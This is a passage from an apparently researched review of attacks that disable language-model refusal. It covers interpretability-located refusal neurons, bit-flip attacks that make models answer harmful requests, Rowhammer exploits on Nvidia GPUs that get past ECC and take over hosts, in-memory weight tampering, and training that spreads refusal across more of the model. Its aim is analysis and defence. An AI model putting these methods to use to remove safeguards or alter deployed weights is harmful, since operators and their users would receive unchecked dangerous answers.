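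Luo and colleagues also found a much larger advantage for sparse features in Llama 3.1 8B (30 to 38 points) and a large one in Gemma 2 27B. In those models, they compared sparse features only with steering at every layer, so it isn't clear whether either advantage would remain in a more closely matched comparison.

Matching the number of components also isn't enough to make a random control comparable, because two sets of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. In their random control, switching off 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B produced harmful answers to only about 1% of requests, which would normally suggest that the features selected for refusal were special. But the random set also cut accuracy on school mathematics from about 70% to 38%, far more than the selected set did.

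A fair control would compare the neurons that interpretability locates with other neurons of the same type, from the same layers and with a similar general influence on the model. Researchers could measure that influence by how much worse the model predicts ordinary text without the neurons. If the faults that disable refusal overlap with the located neurons no more than with the comparison neurons, the overlap is not evidence of a link specific to refusal.

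As a second check, researchers could apply the same localization method to an unrelated behavior, such as arithmetic. Faults that disable refusal should overlap more with the refusal neurons than with the arithmetic neurons. It would also help to include faults that damage ordinary performance just as much but leave refusal working. If those faults hit the refusal neurons just as often, the neurons are probably easy to damage or important to the model in general.

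The comparison also needs a common unit. A neuron has thousands of weights going in and out, so matching neurons is a much looser test than matching weights. Researchers should choose the unit before they see the results, because otherwise they could keep widening it until the two sets of sites overlap.

### Whether interpretability makes harmful sites cheaper to find

Interpretability has made it easier to find some changes that remove refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction using a few hundred example requests, and Kazemi and colleagues report that suppressing any one of the refusal neurons they identified was enough to bypass refusal. Neither result shows that harmful bit flips are equally easy to find, because a bit flip is a much cruder change.

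A quick search can also find sites where changes do little to disable refusal. Liu and colleagues' whole procedure takes less than ten minutes for a model of Qwen3-4B's size on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, but ablating the neurons it found mostly changed the wording of refusals. Coalson and colleagues' search of Llama 2 7B took nine days on a slower processor and found bit flips that made the model answer most harmful requests. The two searches had different goals, so the gap in computing time doesn't show that interpretability would have made Coalson and colleagues' search faster.

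More general research gives reason to doubt that knowing where a behavior occurs shows where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this with facts, using causal tracing, a method that had guided earlier work on editing models. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those activations carried the information needed to produce it.

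Hase and colleagues used tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They also edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a chosen false answer for each fact. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers where the fact was located. At the editing method's usual layer, edits worked slightly worse for facts located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

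The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. But the edits scored at least 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects failure at the last layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. This is also a reason not to rely on tracing, because if an edit works at almost any layer, knowing where the model stores the fact doesn't help much in choosing where to edit.

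The result held with other editing methods, a second model and a second set of facts. The team also tried tasks that should have favored tracing, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which is the closest of their tasks to disabling refusal. Across these tests, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task built to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

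Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. They conclude that tracing shows where information travels during a run, while editing shows where best to intervene. They tested only short factual prompts on two older models without chat training, so their evidence can't establish whether the same is true of refusal.

Newer work on other behaviors also suggests that finding where a model computes something doesn't ensure that intervening there will change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics, such as writing a minus where a plus belongs. In all five models, the sign was determined at identifiable late layers and along a single direction, a simpler picture than researchers have of refusal. Yet the success rate of the same intervention at those layers ranged from 4% to 93%. The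 paper attributes the difference partly to several components producing the same signal and partly to later layers undoing the change.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast the effects of steering from measurements taken beforehand. Knowing where a model represented something did little to improve the forecasts. The model's response to a weaker version of the same steering was much more useful, and this held in three models.

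Refusal may be a more favorable case than these. Liu and colleagues searched for neurons linked to eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and found 50 high-scoring neurons for each. Ablating them weakened refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) but had no effect on the other six behaviors, which included factual recall, mathematics and the choice between English and Chinese. The neurons found for those six evidently responded to the behavior without controlling it. Since the search did find neurons that affect refusal, the negative results for facts don't necessarily apply to it. Those results do mean that a high score isn't enough to show that a neuron controls a behavior, and that researchers have to make a change to learn its effect.

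### What a successful change proves about the mechanism

Even if a fault hits a component located by interpretability and the model stops refusing, refusal may not normally depend on that component. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this kind of success can be misleading.

They began with an earlier method for making Alpaca 7B, a small chat model, more truthful. It picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose output best lets a classifier tell true answers from false ones, then shifts that output towards truthful answers. This worked much better than shifting the output of 16 random heads. By the usual standards, this was strong evidence that the model handled truthfulness in the selected heads.

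Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best change for each set of heads. With these changes, random sets were often as effective as the selected set, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. The selected heads had looked special because the earlier method used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to decide how to shift them, so it worked poorly on heads it would not have chosen.

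Training a single head can work as well as training all of them. Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads, one at a time, and found this was true of five. None of the five had scored well with the classifier. If the 24 were typical, about 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness this way, so it would make little sense to say that truthfulness is located in any one of them.

This criticism applies especially to chosen bit flips because, like the changes that Wang and Veitch trained, they come from a search for whatever produces the desired result. A successful set shows that changing those weights can stop refusal, but not that the model normally uses them to refuse. Similarly, for general damage, Guo and colleagues found that the single bits that could make a model collapse were spread over many layers and types of weights.

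Ablation is somewhat better evidence because it removes a component's contribution without adding a new signal designed to change the behavior. If ablating 50 located neurons weakens the refusal signal and ablating 50 random ones doesn't, the located neurons probably contributed to that signal. A bit flip that makes a weight much larger does add a new signal, so it may disrupt refusal even at a site that normally has little to do with it.

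### What harmful bit flips do to the refusal direction

The most direct evidence about how the flips disable refusal comes from Coalson and colleagues, who compared activations in altered and unaltered copies of Vicuna 13B. They computed the refusal direction in the unaltered copy, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and each copy's activations at the end of harmful requests, layer by layer. If the flips worked by suppressing the refusal direction, this similarity should have been lower in the altered copy.

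The similarity stayed close to its normal level in the model with flipped bits, even though that model refused far less often. An attack that adds text to the prompt lowered the similarity more, and the weight edit from Arditi and colleagues necessarily reduced it to zero. Yet when Coalson and colleagues read the answers, those from the models with flipped bits most resembled those from the models with the weight edit. Two changes can evidently lead to similar answers through different internal mechanisms, so the answers alone can't show which mechanism failed.

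In a second analysis, the researchers compressed Qwen2 7B's last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into a two-dimensional map. The two kinds of request formed separate clusters in the unaltered model and after the bit flips, but after the weight edit most of the harmful requests moved close to the harmless ones. Such maps can distort distances, so this is only supporting evidence. It agrees with the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that some attention heads keep responding to harmful content even when a model answers.

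The model with flipped bits therefore probably still detects that a request is harmful. The flips seem to break a later or separate step that would turn this information into a refusal. If so, they don't disable the best-known part of the refusal mechanism, although they may disable another part.

Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips may instead amplify activations associated with responding. The signal to refuse would then remain, but a stronger signal to answer would outweigh it. They similarly suggest that a large share of the flips are in value layers because queries and keys correspond to how a model recognizes a harmful request, and values to how it responds.

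This is a conjecture, because they didn't identify any activations that represent responding, measure whether the flips increased them, or check whether reducing them would restore the refusals. The argument from value layers is also weak, because a value layer can pass along the fact that a word in the request is dangerous. Corrupting the layer could keep that fact from reaching the parts of the model that use it, which would be a failure of recognition.

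Other explanations fit the measurements equally well. The later layers may have lost the ability to turn the refusal direction into words such as "I'm sorry". The flips may instead suppress a different direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found many that control refusal, and a test of one direction would not detect this. Or the flips may act mainly after the reply has begun, and the researchers took their measurements before that, at the end of the request. They also reported the comparison with the refusal direction for only one of their ten models.

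Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by copying activations from the unaltered model into the altered one, a few at a time, to see which restore refusal. If the flips amplify a signal to respond, returning that signal to its normal strength should make the model refuse again. If the flips instead interrupt the path from recognizing harm to refusing, restoring activations along that path should bring back refusal more effectively than reducing the signal to respond.

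## Memory faults produced on real graphics processors

Most of the evidence on bit flips and refusal comes from simulations in which researchers could flip any bit they chose. Since 2025, several teams have flipped bits in the memory of real graphics cards. A group at the University of Toronto produced three of the main demonstrations, GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. These ruined image classifiers, crashed cards or took control of the whole computer, but none of them measured refusal. Coalson and colleagues ran the only hardware test that did.

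### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A graphics card's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any cell in it, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates one row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the data it corrupts.

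Researchers have known about this effect in the main memory of ordinary computers since 2014. It has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have made memory cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements in which the number of row activations needed for a bit flip fell from 139,000 in one generation of memory to about 10,000 in the next. Newer chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this defense.

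GPUHammer was the first public demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. The attack looked harder there because a graphics card's memory takes longer to respond than a computer's main memory and refreshes more often, which gives a program less time to cause a bit flip.

### What ECC can and can't correct

ECC's extra bits let the hardware detect and correct errors. A toy code that illustrates this stores each bit as four copies, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. When the hardware reads the copies back, it decodes them as whichever of these two valid patterns is closer.

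| Flips in a stored 0000 | Pattern read | Closest valid pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | 0000 | The memory repairs the error |
| Two | 0011 | Neither | The memory detects an error but can't repair it |
| Three | 0111 | 1111 | The memory "repairs" the data to the wrong value |

When three bits flip, the memory changes the one bit that was still correct and reports a successful repair. Engineers call this silent data corruption because nothing alerts the user or the software.

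Practical codes work on the same principle but need far fewer extra bits. Nvidia doesn't publish the code its cards use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from the errors they observed that the cards they studied add one byte to every 16 bytes of data. Each 16-byte chunk has its own protection, so the hardware can repair a thousand flips in a thousand different chunks, and ECC fails only when several flips fall in the same chunk.

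### One flip in an image classifier

GPUHammer produced eight bit flips in about half a gigabyte of memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card, with error correction (ECC) turned off. A single flip lowered accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points in each of five image classifiers. Tom's Hardware reported that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in the worst case, which is about the score from random guessing on the standard test with 1,000 image categories.

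A single bit flip was enough to ruin the classifiers because they stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers and the flip changed the top exponent bit. This result is weak evidence of how robust refusal is, because ruining a model takes fewer flips than making it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

### The one hardware test of refusal

Coalson and colleagues, whose team included all three GPUHammer researchers, used Rowhammer to remove refusal from five language models on a workstation graphics card with error correction (ECC) turned off. The models then answered between 69% and 91% of harmful requests. In simulation, ten models had answered between 80% and 98%.

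The two ranges cover different sets of models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much less successful the attack was on real hardware, but the drop was evidently not large. Only a tiny share of the cells in a card's memory will flip. If refusal failed only when particular bits changed, that restriction should have stopped the attack in most models, but the researchers found other bits that worked. Refusal in these models therefore seems to have many weak points rather than a few critical ones, as the localization studies also suggested.

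This single experiment on one card shows that the simulated result can happen on real hardware under favorable conditions, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a company's deployed model. No published test has repeated it with ECC on.

### From flipped bits to control of the computer

The next demonstrations targeted the computer's own protections instead of model weights. A program on a graphics card can normally reach only its own data. The card enforces this with page tables, which record where each program's data is and are stored in the same memory as that data. A bit flip in a page table can therefore give one program access to another program's memory.

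In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this weakness on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. Starting from a program with no special permissions, they could read and change anything in the card's memory. They copied secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also altered the card's matrix multiplication code, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as high as 80% to zero without changing the classifiers' weights.

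From the card, they took full control of the host, the computer that the card sits in, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Two other attacks published in 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer, also reached the host, but only with the IOMMU off.

GPUBreach makes the number of bit flips a less useful measure of how easily refusal can be broken. The attack needed a suitable flip in a page table rather than several flips in the right weights, and it then gave the attacker access to everything on the card. An attacker with that much control has no particular reason to target refusal through individual bits, and the way a model represents refusal offers no protection. The GPUBreach team didn't test any of this on a model's safety behavior.

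### Flips that ECC can't repair

All of these attacks failed with ECC on, because they produced too few flips for two to be likely to fall in the same chunk. GPUThor produced far more by disturbing the target rows much more intensely. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues tested part of the memory on four workstation cards and measured these rates:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
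| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The highest rate is only about one bit in 23,000. The team extrapolated these figures from four memory banks per card, or a quarter to half a gigabyte. It tested one card of each model, so the A5000's high rate may be peculiar to the card tested.

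In the memory they tested on the four cards, the researchers found 387 chunks with two flips and two chunks with three. ECC would have detected the double errors but could not have repaired them, and it could have missed or miscorrected the triple errors. The A5000 had 306 of the double errors and both triple errors.

The number of double errors is roughly what chance would produce. If n flips land at random among N chunks, about n²/2N chunks will contain two. A gigabyte has about 67 million 16-byte chunks, so at the A5000's flip rate the expected number is about 1,060 double errors per gigabyte, or 265 in the quarter gigabyte tested, which is close to the 306 found. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips, it is about two in every million gigabytes. ECC was therefore a sound defense against the first attack, but it became inadequate once the flip rate rose several thousandfold, because double errors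 increase with the square of the number of flips.

Lin and colleagues could test this directly only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud service hosting the other three cards gave customers no way to switch ECC on. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that the A6000 detected but couldn't repair, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits had flipped, and the hardware flipped a fourth and logged a successful repair, as in the toy code.

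Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. These errors occurred about once an hour on average across the four banks. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives one every two hours, based on a single bank that had 11 such errors in a day. Lin and colleagues estimate that crashes at the hourly rate would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had also run out of spare rows in one bank and flagged itself as faulty.

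The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on. The silent corruption let them do so even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors could also work, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, but that version relied on the IOMMU being off. The preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole takeover of an A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method of producing flips.

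None of this shows that ECC would fail to stop a direct attack on refusal. A detected error crashes the card, which stops the model from answering at all. To change refusal through the weights, an attacker would need errors that ECC missed or repaired wrongly, in weights that affect refusal. The test with ECC on produced one silent corruption in four banks. The GPUThor results concern crashes and system takeover, and they suggest that ECC protects the computer much less well than it protects a model's individual weights.

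### Which kinds of memory have shown flips

All four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The team also tried GPUThor on other cards in the cloud, using a gigabyte of memory on each.

| Memory type | Cards tested with GPUThor | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and newer workstation cards (Ada generation) | None |
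| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM2) | A30 | None |
| Newer high-bandwidth memory (HBM3 and HBM3e) | None listed | Not tested |
| GDDR7 | None listed | Not tested |

Memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable, since several GDDR6 cards showed no flips. Lin and colleagues say those cards may have different built-in defenses that a more sophisticated attack could overcome, or may not be vulnerable at all. These negative results are only mildly reassuring, because the team designed its method around the Ampere workstation cards, and because GPUThor produced tens of thousands of flips on the A6000, where the earlier GPUHammer had produced only eight.

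High-bandwidth memory matters most for large commercial models, because data-center cards such as the A100 and H100 use it. The GPUBreach paper says that nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server cards with this memory. However, the GPUHammer paper cites tests in which HBM2 chips showed bit flips after about 20,000 row activations, though on special laboratory equipment rather than a graphics card.

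The GPUThor paper's tests did not include the A100, and they produced no flips on the A30, which uses the same chip design. The paper says that if silent triple errors occurred on the A100 and later server cards, they would still allow a takeover, because those cards rely on a similar level of ECC. Some news reports went further. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* relayed a claim from the news site BleepingComputer that the takeover can still work on A100 servers.

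The Next Web also says that the takeover worked on all four workstation cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested this only on the A6000. It says the 387 double errors occurred with ECC on, but they came from the tests with ECC off. It also says the researchers found no flips in GDDR7, although their list of tested cards includes none with that memory.

### Nvidia's advice and the cost of ECC

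In July 2025, after GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, which the GPUHammer team had found stopped its attack. Some newer Hopper and Blackwell cards have another form of error correction inside the memory chips, which switches on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Lin and colleagues warn that this form can also fail when several bits flip together, as researchers have shown for the main memory of ordinary computers.

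Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026 in response to GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a card. Nvidia also recommends data-center products where security matters most. OSG also says that ECC alone isn't a complete defense and that a software update can't fully fix the problem.

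The experiments mostly support the new advice. With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the only takeover that worked relied on a silent triple error, and the team found one such error in four banks. Either protection alone was weaker. GPUBreach succeeded with only the IOMMU on, and detected double errors were enough for a takeover with only ECC on. Data-center cards from the A100 onward can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, which would make crashes less disruptive but wouldn't help with silent errors.

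A sudden rise in repaired errors is a good warning sign, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of these errors became unreliable after a few thousand. They suggest building future cards with error-correcting codes that can repair several errors at once, or with memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes the neighboring rows before their bits flip.

On cards with GDDR6 memory, the existing ECC takes up about 6% of the capacity, or roughly 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

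## What access an attacker needs and what deployed systems expose

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can access and wants. The experiments on refusal assume several threat models, so a result that is alarming under one may not matter under another. For example, Rowhammer works only for an attacker whose program already runs on the victim's graphics card, but most people who want a chatbot to stop refusing can only type into it.

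### Four kinds of attacker

| Position | What the experiments assume | Can they change weights? | Can they change activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | Sends prompts and reads replies | No | Only through the choice of prompt |
| Holder of an open-weight model | Has the model file and runs it on their own hardware | Yes, any of them, but only in their own copy | Yes, at any layer |
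| Tenant who shares a card with the victim | Runs a program without special permissions on a card with vulnerable memory, usually with ECC off | A few bits, in places the hardware dictates, or more after taking over the card | Not demonstrated, but possible in principle after taking over the card |
| Insider or intruder with system privileges | Runs code on the server, or controls a device that can reach its memory | Yes, any of them | Yes, in principle |

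An ordinary user can't make any of the changes to weights or activations that researchers have tested. A prompt affects the activations only through the model's normal computation. Users can still benefit from changes someone else makes. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that a developer's own steering made prompt-based attacks more successful. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes the weights of a private copy, but the developer runs the training and can test the result.

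Nearly all the interpretability experiments assume someone who holds the weights and therefore needs no stealth.

The people most at risk from GPUHammer are those who manage cloud computing, where customers rent time on shared hardware, rather than individual home or office users, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. After GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues argued that everyone with a vulnerable card is in danger, because a program without special permissions could take over even a computer that nobody shares. The program would still have to get onto that computer, for instance inside software that the owner installs.

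The risk also depends on how customers share a card. GPUBreach applies to programs that take turns on a card and to containers (isolated packages of software) that run on it side by side. Lin and colleagues left out methods that divide a card into partitions, because providers use those mainly on server cards with high-bandwidth memory. The largest commercial models probably fill whole server cards, which leaves no room for another customer's program. The tenant's attack is more relevant to a small company that runs an open model on part of a rented workstation card.

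Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a bug bounty of only $600, possibly because it saw little danger to its own services. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. That notice suggests that cards from several generations, including the recent Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

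A tenant can also become an intruder by using Rowhammer to take over the whole computer. Two of the 2026 attacks that did this needed the IOMMU to be off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS settings a computer loads when it starts.

The last position includes a cloud provider's administrators and hackers who have broken into a server. An attacker who can run code on the server doesn't need Rowhammer. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) report a lab test in which they used a malicious software module to rewrite a model's weights in the graphics card's memory and corrupt its answers. They warn that security tools focused on the main processor miss such changes. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a product that detects them.

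Confidential computing can limit what insiders can do by encrypting a customer's data in memory, so that even a server administrator can't read it. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged infrastructure access shouldn't be able to see the weights through normal platform control. But the protection doesn't cover flaws in the software that runs the model, leaks through indirect signals such as timing, or physical attacks. Physical attacks on similar protections for main processors already exist. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one in which an attacker who controls the server and adds a device to its memory can feed old encrypted data back to the processor.

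### Eclypsium's demonstration on an Nvidia platform

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which researchers used privileged access to alter a model's weights after the server had loaded them into memory. Lyngaas (2026) reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*).

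The attacker first needs a good deal of access. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the research, says the attacker must reach one of two components and that certain security settings must be off. One component is the data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking, encryption and some security tasks for a server. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a processor that lets administrators manage a server remotely, even when it is switched off. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

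Ordinary security software may not detect an attack from these components, because they work outside the server's main operating system. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, makes this one of its main points.

Attackers could plausibly gain this access. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software used in data centers and wrote nine working exploits. Nvidia warns that a compromised controller can give lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes bypassing the startup protections of an Nvidia DPU and using it to attack the host. However, attackers can exploit a controller's flaws only if they can reach it, and operators can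 keep controllers on a separate network.

Nvidia partnered with Eclypsium on the research but publicly expressed less concern about the attack. A spokesperson reportedly said that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. This doesn't contradict Eclypsium, whose attack required those protections to be off. The important unknown is how many data centers leave them off, and the IOMMU's default setting is a reason not to assume that they are always on.

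Eclypsium and Nvidia both have commercial interests here. Eclypsium sells a platform that checks hardware and its built-in software for tampering, so a frightening demonstration helps its sales. Its product page, *AI Infrastructure*, says that leading AI cloud providers use the platform. Nvidia has reason to reassure the buyers of its hardware, and Eclypsium belongs to Nvidia's program for startups. The best independent support comes from two outside experts on hardware security, who reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible, according to Kalaycı. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but that doesn't mean either agency endorsed the findings.

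Neither example involved refusal. The altered models gave bad answers to questions they would have answered anyway. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report as saying that a subtle change could also push a model towards writing insecure code. The demonstration is good evidence that an intruder can change a loaded model's weights, but it doesn't show how easily such changes can stop a model from refusing.

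### Whether hidden changes to weights add much risk

A skeptic could accept all of these experiments and still think that hidden changes to weights add little danger. Anyone who has an open model can already change it, outsiders don't know a closed model's weights, and someone who controls the system running a model has easier ways to misuse it. If these points hold, hardly anyone has both the need and the ability to alter a few bits of a deployed model.

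People who want harmful answers for themselves can edit a downloaded copy of an open model, and better memory protection in data centers wouldn't stop them. The usual argument for such protection is that an attacker may want to affect a model that someone else operates, and so harm that operator's users.

That reply is weaker for refusal than for other behavior. Refusal matters only when someone makes a request the model should decline. Most people who use a bank's or hospital's chatbot never do, so they wouldn't notice if it stopped refusing. An attacker who wanted to harm them would do better to change the answers to ordinary questions, as in Eclypsium's example of the patient with chest pain.

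There are exceptions. Some users do make dangerous requests, such as asking about methods of suicide, and a model that no longer refused could seriously harm them. An attacker might also want to embarrass the operator. Or the operator's model might have access to tools and private files that a downloaded copy lacks, in which case refusal also helps prevent their misuse.

Keeping weights secret protects the leading commercial models better than it protects most others. Researchers need a model's weights to search for harmful bit flips, and the developers of the leading closed models don't publish theirs. But many companies deploy fine-tuned versions of open models, whose weights remain similar to the public ones. Coalson and colleagues found that flips chosen on one model could remove much of the refusal from another model fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

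Customers may not know that a product is derived from a public model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research showing that country-of-origin labels can obscure which earlier models a product depends on and what behavior it inherits. Hiding this also makes an attacker's work harder, but a company can't assess its exposure without knowing which public model its own product resembles.

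An attacker could also steal a closed model's weights, for example with GPUBreach. But anyone with that much control over a GPU's memory could also change its contents, so they wouldn't need to steal the weights to alter the model.

Intruders who control a server have easier options than flipping bits. They can change the system prompt, replace the model or switch off separate filters, and none of this requires knowing how the model represents refusal. Some attackers can change a model's behavior without controlling the server. In August 2026, Nvidia patched a serious flaw in NemoClaw, part of its software for AI agents. Starting from a malicious website, researchers had used the flaw to reach a program that runs models and persistently change a model's behavior, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

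The best reply to this part of the objection is that checks on stored files don't catch tampering in memory. Eclypsium argues, in a passage in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), that a component with enough privileges "can alter that state after the normal verification steps have completed."

The same passage lists system prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) among the things an intruder could change in memory. The reply is a good argument for checking running models as well as their files, but it gives no reason to think an intruder would bother with individual bits. Higher-level changes can also be hard to see. Elad Luz, head of research at the company Oasis, told SiliconANGLE that the change in the NemoClaw attack sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see."

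The number of bits that must change matters mainly for a tenant, who can corrupt a little of someone else's memory but can't write to it freely. Changing 25 or fewer can be enough to remove refusal, so a tenant could do it with Rowhammer under favorable conditions. Rowhammer would be useless if the attack took millions of precise changes. The number hardly matters for an intruder who can overwrite whole layers.

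The added risk is therefore greatest for an operator that runs a version of an open model on a shared workstation card with ECC off. This setup is realistic because some cloud providers leave ECC off by default. However, it differs greatly from how the leading developers run their models, and even in this setup GPUBreach gives the tenant a more general way to attack.

### Exposure through suppliers

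Some attackers could act before an operator installs anything. A typical AI server contains parts and software from many companies, and the model may come from yet another. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, points to counterfeit chips and ways to bypass the protections in server firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages hardware. Eclypsium says on its product page that some components arrive already tampered with. This is plausible, but Eclypsium sells inspections and has a commercial interest in the claim.

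A malicious model supplier can disable refusal more simply by training the model not to refuse. The operator has a fair chance of catching this by testing the model before deployment. Testing is less useful against a weakness that has no effect until something else goes wrong. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found in *RegionAlign* that a malicious supplier could make later memory faults more damaging to a model's accuracy without noticeably changing its normal performance. However, they didn't measure refusal, and none of their 2,500 attempts on real hardware hit the intended part of the model.

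### The record of real cases

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone disabling refusal in another operator's deployed model by altering its weights or activations. The known examples of tampering with loaded weights are research tests by universities and security companies. The NemoClaw attack was also a demonstration, and it changed a model's behavior without flipping bits in memory.

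People have removed refusal from open models outside the laboratory by editing downloaded copies. They share the edited models openly, often advertising that the models no longer refuse. This ordinary use of an open model is consistent with the skeptic's argument and requires no access to anyone else's system.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that attacks on deployed models don't happen. A change in memory may leave no trace once the server reloads the model. A user who receives a harmful answer might not report it, and an operator who hears of it would probably suspect a clever prompt first, since prompts cause such failures far more often.

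But we would also expect a lack of cases if attackers have had no reason to try. Rowhammer on a separate graphics card has been public only since 2025 and takes unusual skill, and many people already get the answers they want through prompts or edited open models.

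## Training refusal to depend on more of the model

Developers can't stop someone from altering a downloaded copy of an open model, but they can try to make small alterations less effective. Since 2025, several teams have retrained models so that refusal no longer depends on a few components. Engineers call this redundancy, which means that if one part fails, others can do its job.

Most of the methods use roughly the same recipe. On harmful requests, the researchers switch off some of the model's components and train it to refuse without them. On harmless requests, they usually leave the model intact and train it to keep answering as before. Training then minimizes

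loss = (error in refusing, with components switched off) + λ × (change in answers to harmless requests),

where λ sets how much the answers to harmless requests count. If they didn't count at all, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. After training, the researchers switch all the components back on, so the finished model runs normally.

### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

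Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, retrained four chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. While training on 256 harmful requests, they randomly turned off attention heads, giving each head a 50% chance of being off each time. They included all layers to avoid tailoring the method to one model.

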